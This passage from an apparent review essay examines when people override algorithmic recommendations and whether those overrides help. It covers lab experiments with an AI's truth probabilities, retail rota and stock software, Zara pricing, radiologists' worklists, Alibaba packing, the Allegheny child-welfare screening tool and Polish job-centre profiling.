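People did worse than the AI whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. They also put less work into those statements, spending about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement certain to be true than when it gave 50%. Checking less makes sense when a reliable AI gives a near-certain rating, because there are few errors to find, but people still overruled it too often.

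An example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, or odds of 9 to 1. A participant glances at a web page that seems to contradict the statement. If she is three times as likely to get that impression when the statement is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 3 to 1, and she should still answer "true". If she mistakenly believes she is twenty times as likely to get it, the odds become 9 to 20 and she answers "false". She would also answer "false" if she weighed the impression correctly but treated the AI's 90% as 70%.

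People may overrule an AI because they distrust it, for example by treating its 90% probability as 70%, or because they are overconfident in what they learned from a glance at the evidence. Telling them how good the AI is would not correct the overconfidence. To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues first estimated how good participants' own evidence was, using statements they had judged without the AI. They then worked out how much weight participants gave that evidence when they could also see the AI's probability. Overconfidence explained almost all of the excess overruling. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

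This explanation is less certain than the accuracy figures because the researchers did not register the analysis in advance and assumed that the same measured effort yields equally good evidence with and without the AI. Agarwal and others had earlier blamed distrust of the AI instead, so the cause may vary with the task. Some answers were also wrongly counted as errors. When the researchers checked 50 statements by hand, they disagreed with the official answer on three and could not settle three more.

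In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, people can remain mistaken about a machine's quality because they lack feedback. Missing feedback can hardly be the reason here, since participants saw the right answer after every statement, although 30 statements may be too few to learn much from.

Agarwal and colleagues then tested different divisions of labour on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged 40 statements.

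| Who decides | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Accuracy was highest when people judged only the statements the AI was not confident about. Showing people the AI's probability for those statements made no measurable difference. Their judgement still helped, since accepting the AI's answer every time would have been about 1.6 points less accurate than this arrangement. A stronger AI would probably be confident about more statements and leave fewer for people to judge.

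A manager who sees only "6 cashiers" can't divide her attention like this, because the screen doesn't show whether a Thursday is routine or hard for the software to predict.

### How the same person can trust too much and too little

The same person can accept wrong output (automation bias) and reject correct output (algorithm aversion). Suppose 20 of 100 automated rotas are wrong, and a manager who can't tell the wrong ones from the good ones changes 25 of the 100 at random. On average, she changes 5 wrong rotas and 20 good ones. If training makes her more suspicious and she changes 50 instead, the averages rise to 10 wrong rotas and 40 good ones. To reduce both errors, she would have to get better at telling wrong rotas from good ones.

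The experiments suggest that people are most likely to accept wrong output when they see it before forming a view, when it agrees with their prejudices, or when the system fails to report something it should have. Effort also matters. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, a more precise AI cut people's effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. This result fits Huang and colleagues' model.

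People are more likely to reject advice when they have a view of their own, especially if they overrate the evidence for it. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019) in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Participants changed their minds in only a minority of cases, but they knew the computer was wrong 32% of the time, so some of this reluctance may have been reasonable.

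Most of Agudo's participants refused the wrong rating, but it still moved many of them away from the answer they would have given alone.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Agudo and colleagues modelled their fictitious AI on RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons use to assess whether inmates will reoffend. They cite a report that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time. That figure covers all of its assessments, right or wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the 83% of errors that people caught in the laboratory. But if RisCanvi were wrong in a third of cases, as the fictitious AI was, officials would catch only about 10% of its errors even if every change they made was a correction.

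An official who changes a RisCanvi rating needs another person to validate the change, whereas Agudo's participants only had to click a button. They also had no boss who might prefer the computer's answer, no daily quota of cases and no colleague who would have to redo the paperwork.

Participants also met far more errors than most users of a working system would. Theories of checking predict that people check less carefully as errors get rarer. If so, catch rates from experiments with an error in every third case are too high for a workplace where one rota in a hundred is wrong. The experiments' short length probably raises catch rates too. The median participant in Agarwal and colleagues' first experiment finished in 44 minutes, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill or get into the habit of approving whatever comes up. But a manager who uses the same software for a year may learn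 where it tends to fail, which a participant can't do in an afternoon.

Laboratory experiments also tend to remove the best reason for overriding software, which is having information it lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their AI only information that the professionals could also see, so the professionals could weigh the facts differently but had no extra facts to add. Agarwal's participants came closer to having private information because they could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and they outperformed it on the statements where its confidence was low. Experiments without private information can show that people fail to correct errors in front of them, but can't measure the value of a manager's local knowledge.

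These participants also risked little by overruling the machine. A wrong answer cost Agarwal's participants 35 cents whether they had followed the AI or overruled it. At work, an employer can penalise someone for the override itself.

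## Company records and field experiments: managers who change schedules and orders

Company records show how managers use scheduling and ordering software in everyday work, and a few companies have run experiments on letting people override it. The experiments concern stock and restocking, so the evidence about staff schedules comes mainly from records.

### Five years of grocery schedules

*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2022) examines how store performance changes when managers override software that forecasts demand and schedules staff. It is the closest study to the example of the manager with the closed street. A 2024 version, which Harvard Business School's *Publications* summarises, examines whether head office should let managers override the software at all. It uses five years of administrative records from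 a large grocery retailer with over 500 stores. The study is still a working paper, and *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules* cites a 2026 version under a new title, "Human-algorithm interactions in labor scheduling decisions".

The study is also the first chapter of Kwon's (2024) dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*. Kwon describes it as examining how managers can increase a store's labour productivity by overriding the tool, which implies that some overrides help, but not that most do.

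Records like these are hard to interpret because managers don't override at random. On an ordinary afternoon, the six cashiers in the shop on the closed street work a total of 24 hours and serve 240 customers, or 10 per paid hour. If 120 customers come on the Thursday of the closure and the manager has cut the rota to four cashiers, who work 16 hours, they serve 7.5 per paid hour. Six cashiers would have served only 5 per paid hour that day, so her override raised productivity by half. An analyst who compared changed rotas with unchanged ones would wrongly conclude that it had cut productivity by a quarter.

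To measure the effect of an override, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened in the same shop on the same day under the original rota. Comparing similar days works only if the records include what made a day unusual, and they won't include what only the manager knew. It is safer to use something that changes how much managers override without affecting customers, such as a new head-office rule that reaches some stores months before others.

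The choice of outcome matters too, because labour productivity, usually measured as sales divided by hours worked, can rise while profit falls. For example, a shop that sells $10,000 of goods with 100 hours of work has sales of $100 an hour. If the manager cuts 10 hours and the shop loses $800 of sales, sales per hour rise to about $102. At an hourly wage of $15, the cut saves $150, but if the shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales, it loses $240 from the missed sales.

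### How often managers change the rota

*Managing Labor in Retail Stores and Supply Chain*, a post by the analytics company C5i about a webinar with Raman, reports that store managers override scheduling software 66% of the time. This figure is weak evidence because Raman advises the company and the post doesn't define an override. If any change to a rota counts as one, a manager who altered 2% of shifts at random would override about 64% of 50-shift rotas. The post also describes research on "over a trillion shifts". At 250 shifts a year each, the 14 million people it counts in American retail would need nearly 300 years to work that many.

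The C5i post offers a plausible reason for frequent changes. According to C5i, forecasts of the labour needed over a year are off by less than 1%, but hourly forecasts can be off by as much as 50%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out over a year, but a manager has to staff each hour. According to the post, about 10% of workers also fail to show up for their shifts. If absences are independent, a shop with six cashiers on the rota would be missing at least one of them on 47% of afternoons, and someone would have to change the rota even if the forecast was perfect.

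Other changes have nothing to do with demand. Managers correct schedules the software built from inaccurate data. They also approve requests for time off, and C5i reports that experienced staff are more likely to have theirs approved. A manager who swaps two cashiers because one has a hospital appointment changes the schedule without disagreeing with the software's forecast. An override rate that includes such swaps overstates how often managers think the software is wrong about demand.

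### Car parts at different ages

People may override a tool mainly in unusual cases, which makes those cases hard to compare with the rest. An experiment avoids this problem if the company decides where overrides are possible. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

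That average combines gains and losses. Overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage and lowered it for mature and declining products. Suppose growth-stage products earned a fifth of the retailer's profit and overrides raised profit on them by 5%. For the overall loss to be 5.77%, overrides would have to lower profit on everything else by about 8.5%. With these made-up numbers, banning all overrides would avoid the 5.77% loss, while allowing them only for growth-stage products would avoid that loss and add 1% to profit.

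The stage matters because the tool learns from past sales. A part that garages have bought for ten years has a long sales record, and the merchant probably knows little beyond it. A part for a recent car model has a short record, and its sales will rise as the cars age and need repairs. The merchant may know how many of those cars are on the road or what garages are asking for.

The *Management Science* editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a bad habit that could produce the same pattern. In experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), people predicting demand tended to take a fixed weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, whether or not they knew anything useful. For example, a merchant whose estimates are typically off by 30 units, with errors independent of the tool's, might always take the midpoint between his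 estimate and the tool's.

| Product | Tool's typical error | Merchant's typical error | Typical error after splitting the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Growth-stage | 40 | 30 | 25 |

The same habit makes the forecast worse for the mature product and much better for the new one. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm uses made this mistake less common. In scheduling, the closest match to the new product might be a shop that opened two months ago, or an old shop whose nearest competitor has just closed.

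### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

A later experiment at an American car-parts chain had the opposite result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2025) found that letting merchants adjust the forecasts fed into a stock algorithm raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with automation alone. The adjustments helped most for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

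The result may differ because of what the merchants changed. A merchant who expects to sell 120 brake pads instead of 100 can raise the forecast to 120 and let the algorithm calculate how many to stock. If he changes the stock quantity directly, he also has to weigh the cost of running out against the cost of unsold pads, which the algorithm probably does better. Similarly, a shop manager who halves the customer forecast still lets the software calculate how many cashiers are needed, while one who deletes names from the rota has to work that out herself.

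The two experiments don't show whether this explains the difference, because neither compared both kinds of override. The tools, merchants and mix of products may also have differed. But the second result does show that human changes to a good algorithm don't always lose money.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast does not always bring more profit. Suppose a shop will sell 8, 10 or 12 units of a part, each equally likely, and it loses $40 for every sale it misses and $5 for every unit left over. Ten is the most accurate forecast, but stocking 10 costs an average of $30 in missed sales and leftovers, while stocking 12 costs only $10. A researcher who judged merchants only by forecast accuracy could therefore count a profitable change as a mistake.

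### Two changes per vending machine

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested limited overrides in a randomised experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company. The company has more than 59,000 machines and 4,000 products, and an AI system decided how much stock to put in each machine. One group of workers couldn't override it, another could override it freely, and a third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

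Free overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut stock by 1.28%, about two-thirds as much, without harming sales.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers choosing better products to override when they had fewer chances. For example, a worker might have doubts about ten products in a machine and be right about 80% of the two he is surest of, but only 40% of the other eight. Slightly more than half of his changes would be mistakes if he changed all ten, compared with about 20% if he changed only the two he was surest of. The limit makes him more selective without anyone training him or changing the algorithm.

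The benefits were largest for experienced workers, growth-stage products and products on which workers had strong incentives. Growth-stage products also stood out in another experiment, in a different industry and country.

A fixed limit on changes works less well when one fact affects every decision. If a school closes for the holidays, its vending machine needs less of every product, and a worker who can reduce only two has to overfill the rest. Similarly, on the day of a street closure, a manager limited to two rota changes could remove two cashiers but couldn't also move the breaks of the other four.

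| What people could change | Average effect | Where judgement helped most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool's decisions (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Profitability down 5.77% | Growth-stage products |
| Forecasts fed into the algorithm (Kesavan and colleagues) | Profitability up 4.92% | High margins, little sales history, large suppliers |
| Restocking quantities, freely (Zhao and colleagues) | Stock down 1.95%, sales down 1.19% | Not separated here |
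| Up to two reductions per machine (Zhao and colleagues) | Stock down 1.28%, no harm to sales | Experienced workers, growth-stage and high-incentive products |

### Why Zara's managers changed prices

In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used data from seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara to study why managers make bad overrides. In each country, one manager sets the clearance prices and usually revises them every week for 10 to 12 weeks. Software that recommended prices raised revenue by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot, but when Zara rolled it out in 2010, managers ignored the recommendations too often.

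Before they had the software, the managers set prices based on how long the remaining stock would last. That can conflict with maximising revenue, which was their goal. For example, a manager who could sell 100 shirts at €10 or 80 at €15 would bring in €1,200 instead of €1,000 by charging the higher price, even with 20 shirts left over.

Managers kept their old habit after the new software was introduced. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional week that stock would take to sell out was associated with a 2.3% higher probability that the manager would depart from the recommended price, and with departures that were 10.8% larger. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca modelled whether to deviate and how far to deviate as separate decisions, since a factor could affect one without the other.

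For managers of Zara's own stores, each extra price to set was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of deviating from the software's recommendations and with 22.6% larger deviations. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to deviate less when they had more prices to set, which fits theories that busy managers accept recommendations because checking takes effort. The store managers' old method had involved merging price categories so that they had fewer prices to decide. Overriding may have been easier for them than accepting the recommendations, so a high override rate isn't evidence that people are checking carefully.

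Zara then changed the screen twice. First it displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. Later it added a reference point to help them interpret the number. After both changes, the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, so they still departed from them in about 44% of cases.

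That estimate compares changes over time between groups, so it assumes the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. It also measures adherence, which is valuable only when the recommendations are good. The 2008 pilot gives some reason to think Zara's were, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the changes increased revenue too. They point out that Zara had deliberately left its managers free to deviate. It could improve their decisions by showing them the software's objective, without making the prices binding.

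### Ordering too much, too early or too late

Store managers also change automatic stock orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a summary of a field experiment, describes managers who put off ordering when the system recommended it and rushed to order when it didn't. When they did follow a recommendation, they tended to order more than the system recommended.

Managers followed the algorithm least when it was most precise. They followed it most when it was least precise and their own judgement was most valuable. The researchers call this the "compliance trap" and attribute it to managers trusting themselves with easy decisions and turning to the software for hard ones. Participants in the study by Agarwal and colleagues also overruled the AI too often when its confidence was high.

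Other company records suggest that managers can be better at choosing when to override. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of parts stocking in which the odds of an override were 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand. Managers' changes to those parts improved stocking decisions, because managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in a part's chances of selling. But they overrode recommendations for volatile parts only slightly more often. If they overrode 20% of recommendations for stable parts, for example, they would have overridden about 21% for volatile ones.

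The two studies differ on whether managers override more often when demand is hard to predict, but both found that managers' judgement is more useful then. An employer could therefore flag the orders for which the software's recommendations are least certain, whether its managers tend to override too often or too rarely.

Some bad overrides come from pressure rather than poor judgement. According to The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, store managers override AI forecasts to avoid empty shelves. Customers complain about empty shelves, but few people see the lettuce that staff throw away. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research on a large retailer's records, reports that managers' discretion can harm performance when outside pressure or badly aligned incentives influence them. If a company blames a manager for empty shelves but never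 for waste, she will order too much even when she believes the forecast. Explaining the algorithm to her won't change that, but holding her responsible for waste as well might.

### From lower profit to a ban

An average loss from overrides, such as the 5.77% loss, is a reason to ban them only if the company can't tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. The car-parts retailer could at least separate growth-stage products from the rest. Of the three options in the vending experiment, limited overrides did better than a ban on stock, without hurting sales. The *Management Science* editors also describe a field experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) on loans, in which evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either alone in all four versions tested. The evaluators added the most value when they used signs that the algorithm was internally inconsistent to decide when to overrule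 it.

Ordering stock is also an imperfect guide to scheduling staff. A shop can sell a spare brake pad next month, but it can't save an idle cashier's hour for a busier day. Managers also know things about their staff that have no equivalent for brake pads, such as who works well together. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reported that Amazon warehouse managers complained about staffing software that ignored employees' particular strengths.

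Profit also doesn't measure all of a schedule's effects on workers. On the day of the street closure, a manager who cancels two four-hour shifts at $15 an hour saves the shop $120. The two cashiers lose that $120 in wages, so most of the company's recorded gain is a transfer from them. They have the afternoon free, but one may already have paid $30 for childcare.

An analyst who looks only at profit can also mistake a helpful override for a bad one. If a manager moves a cashier's shift so the cashier can collect his daughter from school, the rota may fit demand slightly less well and cost the shop $10 in sales. If the move saves the cashier $40, the shop and the cashier together are $30 better off.

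None of the main results in these studies includes such costs. The two car-parts experiments measure profitability, and the second also measures forecast accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measure stock and sales, the Zara study measures adherence and revenue, and the experiment on automatic orders measures ordering behaviour and stock performance. The omission is fairly small for stock decisions, although staff still have to unload any extra stock. It matters much more for Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, who study changes to people's hours but measure the store's performance.

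Another chapter of Kwon's dissertation, written with Raman, comes closer to measuring the harm to workers. It studies how inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence, and argues that such schedules may harm employees' well-being even when they help managers match staff to demand. But lateness and absence also hurt the employer, and the chapter covers inconsistent schedules in general, whether a manager or the software caused them. Hannah Farkas of Columbia University, in a 2025 working paper whose abstract appears in National Affairs' *real work*, writes that cancelled shifts and unpredictable hours impose significant costs on workers, and that a lack of data has made these costs hard to study.

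Some of these harms eventually show up in the company's accounts. Store productivity rose by 5.1% when Gap gave staff more predictable schedules, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity*. Other harms may never appear there. A worker interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (2026) missed the contact they had with managers and colleagues before an AI system took over coordination. This is a loss to the worker even if they stay in the job and work just as fast.

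Counting the effects on workers wouldn't always strengthen the case for overrides. A manager who keeps adjusting the rota to match demand can be the main source of unpredictable hours, and a cashier might prefer a mediocre schedule that nobody changes. Two managers with the same override rate could also affect workers differently, if one mostly approves requests for time off and the other mostly cancels shifts. To tell them apart, a company would have to record who asked for each change, how much notice the worker got and how many paid hours the worker gained or lost.

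## Work logs: staff who depart from assigned tasks and priority scores

Managers override software when they edit other people's rotas, and staff override it when they take their own tasks out of order, do them differently or disregard a priority score. The systems that assign the work log many of the staff's changes, so researchers can study millions of them. But the logs usually record only what people changed, not whether the software was wrong.

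### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Reviewer A changes 50 recommendations, of which 40 were wrong. Reviewer B changes 50 at random, of which two or three were wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, but A catches 80% of the wrong recommendations and B catches about 5%. If each change turns a wrong recommendation into a right one or the reverse, A leaves 20 wrong recommendations and B leaves about 95, compared with 50 if nobody had checked.

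B's catch rate equals his override rate because he can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone. A reviewer who changed every recommendation would have a rate of 100% on both measures.

Staff can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they change, so an override rate at least sets an upper limit on the catch rate.

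Studies of radiologists and warehouse packers measure how often staff depart from instructions or how much time those departures add, so they don't show how often staff catch the system's mistakes. The closest evidence on that comes from a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania, where a fault made the system display wrong scores and researchers later calculated the correct ones.

### Radiologists who choose the next scan

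Radiology departments often have doctors read scans in the order they arrive. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez, Clark and colleagues used records of 2.4 million diagnoses to study doctors who read scans out of order. Doctors did this more as they gained experience. They tended to group similar scans and to take scans they expected to finish quickly. Departing from the order made them slower, even though both habits sound efficient.

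As with managers' changes to rotas, a simple comparison could mislead, because a doctor may leave the order when she is tired or when the scan at the front looks difficult. But scans reached the doctors' queues at random, so chance determined whether a quick or similar scan was waiting behind the one at the front. Having such a scan in the queue makes a doctor more likely to leave the order and has no other obvious effect on how fast she reads. Researchers call this source of chance variation an instrumental variable, and they can use it in place of an experiment.

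Suppose doctors depart from the assigned order 30% of the time when no case further back in the queue is tempting, and 50% of the time when one is. If the average reading takes 300 seconds without a tempting case and 305 seconds with one, the extra departures account for the 5-second difference. They occur in a fifth of readings, so each one adds about 25 seconds, or 8%.

The method assumes that a tempting queue slows doctors only by leading them to take scans out of order. But a doctor who looks through the queue and then takes the first scan anyway has also lost time, and the method would wrongly count that time as part of the delay caused by departing from the order.

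The size of the loss depended on which scan the doctor picked. In one version of the model in the online appendix, an inexperienced doctor took about 14% longer than expected for that type of scan when she jumped ahead to the quickest one in the queue, and about 5% longer when she jumped ahead to one that resembled the last. When a similar scan came up next without her choosing it, she was about 1% faster. So repetition helps a little, but finding a similar scan takes more time than it saves.

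Experience reduced the loss only slowly. In the same version of the model, a doctor who had read 100,000 scans lost about three percentage points less by departing than a new doctor did. Ibanez and colleagues also tested whether departures made doctors faster later, and found that a doctor's past departures had no effect on current speed. According to Pearson's *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time*, an earlier version of the work put the average slowdown at 13% and the time lost at 2,494 hours a year.

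Productivity here means how quickly radiologists read scans, and none of the models in the online appendix measures whether the diagnosis was right. A radiologist who spends 20 seconds moving a worrying scan to the front of the queue therefore counts as less productive, even if he spots a bleed an hour sooner. These results give good reason to doubt that doctors save time by reordering their queues, but a hospital would need other data to learn whether patients benefit.

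### When the pay and the priorities disagree

Radiologists may also have a financial reason to depart from the priority order. ITN (2023), a medical imaging trade magazine, described a study by Bernardo Quiroga of West Virginia University and his coauthors. The study covered 115 radiologists who read 2.1 million scans for 62 hospitals. They worked from home and chose scans from a shared pool. The hospitals had given each scan one of four priorities, so the radiologists were departing from human judgement displayed by software.

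Quiroga and his coauthors found that radiologists chose lower-priority scans that paid well for the work involved over higher-priority scans that paid badly. Radiologists who work remotely often earn a fixed amount per scan, however long it takes. In 2022, American public health insurance valued one unit of this work at $33.59. If all of that went to the radiologist, a one-unit scan that took 5 minutes would pay $6.72 a minute, while a 1.5-unit scan that took 15 minutes would pay half as much per minute.

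Quiroga stressed that the data don't suggest radiologists were putting off medically urgent scans. Delays were most common among "expedited" scans, which have little clinical urgency but may be all a patient is waiting for before going home and freeing a bed. An override rate would count a radiologist who departs from the order for money the same as one who has noticed something alarming in a patient's notes.

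Correcting the pay rates would remove the motive, but Quiroga considers that too costly. He suggests that the platform could instead hide well-paid routine scans while expedited ones are close to their deadlines, without the radiologists knowing. A radiologist with a good medical reason to read a hidden scan first could not do so, and would not know to object.

When AI triage software puts urgent scans first, doctors have less need to depart from the list order, so a departure no longer means the same thing. In a 2026 study of an AI-sorted list at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, Liew describes real-world evidence of AI triage's effect on hospital operations as limited. The study tests the list together with AI-assisted report writing and measures how long reports take. Like the work on queues, it can show whether doctors get faster, but a study of overrides would need to record which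 scans doctors moved and whether those patients turned out to be urgent.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

Software can also prescribe how to do a task. In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages and that the departures increased packing time.

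They distinguish two reasons for departing. In an "information deviation", the packer has information the algorithm lacks and a better solution. For example, she might see that a lamp is wider than the size in the database. In a "complexity deviation", she is unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly, or uses her discretion. For example, the algorithm might fit eleven oddly shaped items into a small box in a way that would take her several minutes to reproduce.

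Sun and colleagues then redesigned the algorithm instead of trying to make packers follow it. The new version uses machine learning to predict which packages workers will move to a larger box, and assigns those packages a larger box from the start. In a randomised field experiment, Alibaba sent some orders to the new algorithm and others to the original.

For the packages the redesign targeted, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The larger boxes may use more material, but Miller (2020) reports in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that the savings from fewer delays outweigh this and that the algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

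The time saved is surprisingly large, given that only 5.7 in every 100 targeted packages avoided a switch. If those packages accounted for the whole saving, each switch must have added about four-fifths of an average packing time. That is possible if workers had to unpack and start again, but the roomier boxes probably also saved time for packers who would have followed the original instructions.

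The override rate fell here because the software adapted to the workers, not because they followed instructions more closely. This is an improvement only if the workers' departures are sensible, since an algorithm trained to predict departures will learn the lazy ones too. Alibaba could check this by measuring packing time and the cost of boxes. The method also works only for departures that recur often enough to predict. The algorithm could learn that packers want more room for orders with many items, but not that a particular lamp had arrived that morning in the wrong carton.

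The same distinction would apply to a delivery driver who leaves her planned route. She might know that a loading bay is blocked until ten, or she might find a sequence of 140 stops too awkward to follow. The company could plan the next day's route around a recurring blockage, but it would have to ask her about any other reason for leaving the route, because the log would contain only her position.

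### Screeners who saw the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It uses county records to estimate how likely each child is to end up in care and how likely the hotline is to receive another call about them. It then displays the highest score for any child the call concerns. If a child's score for ending up in care is at least 18, the tool labels the call "mandatory", and the worker can decide against an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

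Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some of the inputs were wrong. In particular, database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family's past contact with the authorities could be missing from its score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

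Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label and overrode the other 34%, even though overriding required approval. When the label was wrong, they investigated 57% of cases and overrode 43%. Overriding labels at random at the same overall rate would have caught 34% of the wrong ones, so the workers could tell wrong labels from right ones, but not very well.

Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that workers chose well. They did not pick out scores that were too high in the same way, except among the highest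 scores.

In the flight-simulator experiments, even training did not help people notice what the system had failed to flag. The screeners were better at this, perhaps because a screener had already heard each call, whatever its score, whereas a security analyst may never open an incident at the bottom of the list. Screeners may also think it worse to leave a child in danger than to visit a family needlessly.

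It is less certain that the screeners noticed errors in the scores. A screener who ignored the scores would appear to catch every error, because wrong scores couldn't affect her decisions. The screeners did pay some attention to the scores, since their decisions matched the recalculated scores more closely after the launch. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58% before the launch. But among these cases, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the displayed score didn't cause the whole rise.

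One possible explanation is that screeners had learned from the tool which facts matter. Another is that most displayed scores were correct or close, leaving too few badly wrong ones to measure the pattern precisely. The recalculated scores could also include facts that emerged later, such as a change in who the county believed had harmed the child. An investigation could uncover such facts, so some displayed scores may seem too low only because a screener sent someone to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these later changes mattered less than the zeros.

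### Whether the screeners' changes were improvements

Recalculating a score can show that the displayed score was wrong, but not whether a family needed an investigation. To judge that, researchers have to compare decisions with what happened to the children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) did this twice for the Allegheny tool, first in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* and then in an extended analysis, after the county sent them a corrected dataset. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated as high risk.

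| | Tool alone | Workers using the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black children investigated | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, original data | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Accuracy, corrected data | 48.4% | 50.4% |

The investigation rates in the table come from the corrected data. In both analyses, the racial gap in these rates was much smaller when workers used the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap had been 7.8 points before workers had the tool. Their overrides prevented the larger gap that full automation would have created, but did little to change the gap that already existed.

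The size of the gap that workers prevented also depends on the hypothetical policy used for comparison. If the county had automatically investigated only children with a mandatory label, it would have investigated 32.5% of black children and 20.8% of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points. That is still wider than the gap under the workers' decisions, although this policy would have led to far fewer investigations.

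The tool had seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but it was 2 points less accurate when the researchers used corrected data, with the county's new records and rules for excluding cases. Stapleton and colleagues now say they can't draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate.

Better data might not settle the question, because the decision affects the outcome. Suppose a screener investigates a family and the county then takes the child into care. The high score looks correct, but the child might have stayed at home if nobody had visited. Workers also disagreed with what the tool was built to predict. Stapleton and colleagues compare grading the workers on the tool's targets to judging players at a game they aren't playing. The 43% is therefore a catch rate for wrong labels, and we don't know how often workers caught wrong decisions about children.

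*Better Together?*, a 2025 field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. This finding is compatible with the Allegheny results, since workers and a tool can each correct some of the other's disparities.

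### Clerks in Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the government's plan to scrap the system.

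Clerks collected part of the data in an interview on the computer. The questions sounded open, but the clerk had to choose from fixed answers, including 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. Suppose a woman's main obstacle is that the first bus leaves her village after the factory's morning shift has started. A clerk who learns this still has to choose one of the 22 answers. The algorithm then calculated a score and assigned the profile.

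*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) examines the clerks' oversight of this result. Even a count of the profiles they changed would give only an override rate, though a very low rate could show that they caught few of the errors. For example, if clerks changed one profile in 200 and a tenth of all profiles were wrong, they would have caught at most 5% of the errors.

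The true error rate is harder to find. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that restricted access to algorithms used in social policy often makes it impossible to know whether the statistical models behind them were sound.

AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. Many unemployed people also filed complaints under administrative law about their profiles. Blind trust in the computer is therefore unlikely to be the main reason if clerks left wrong profiles in place.

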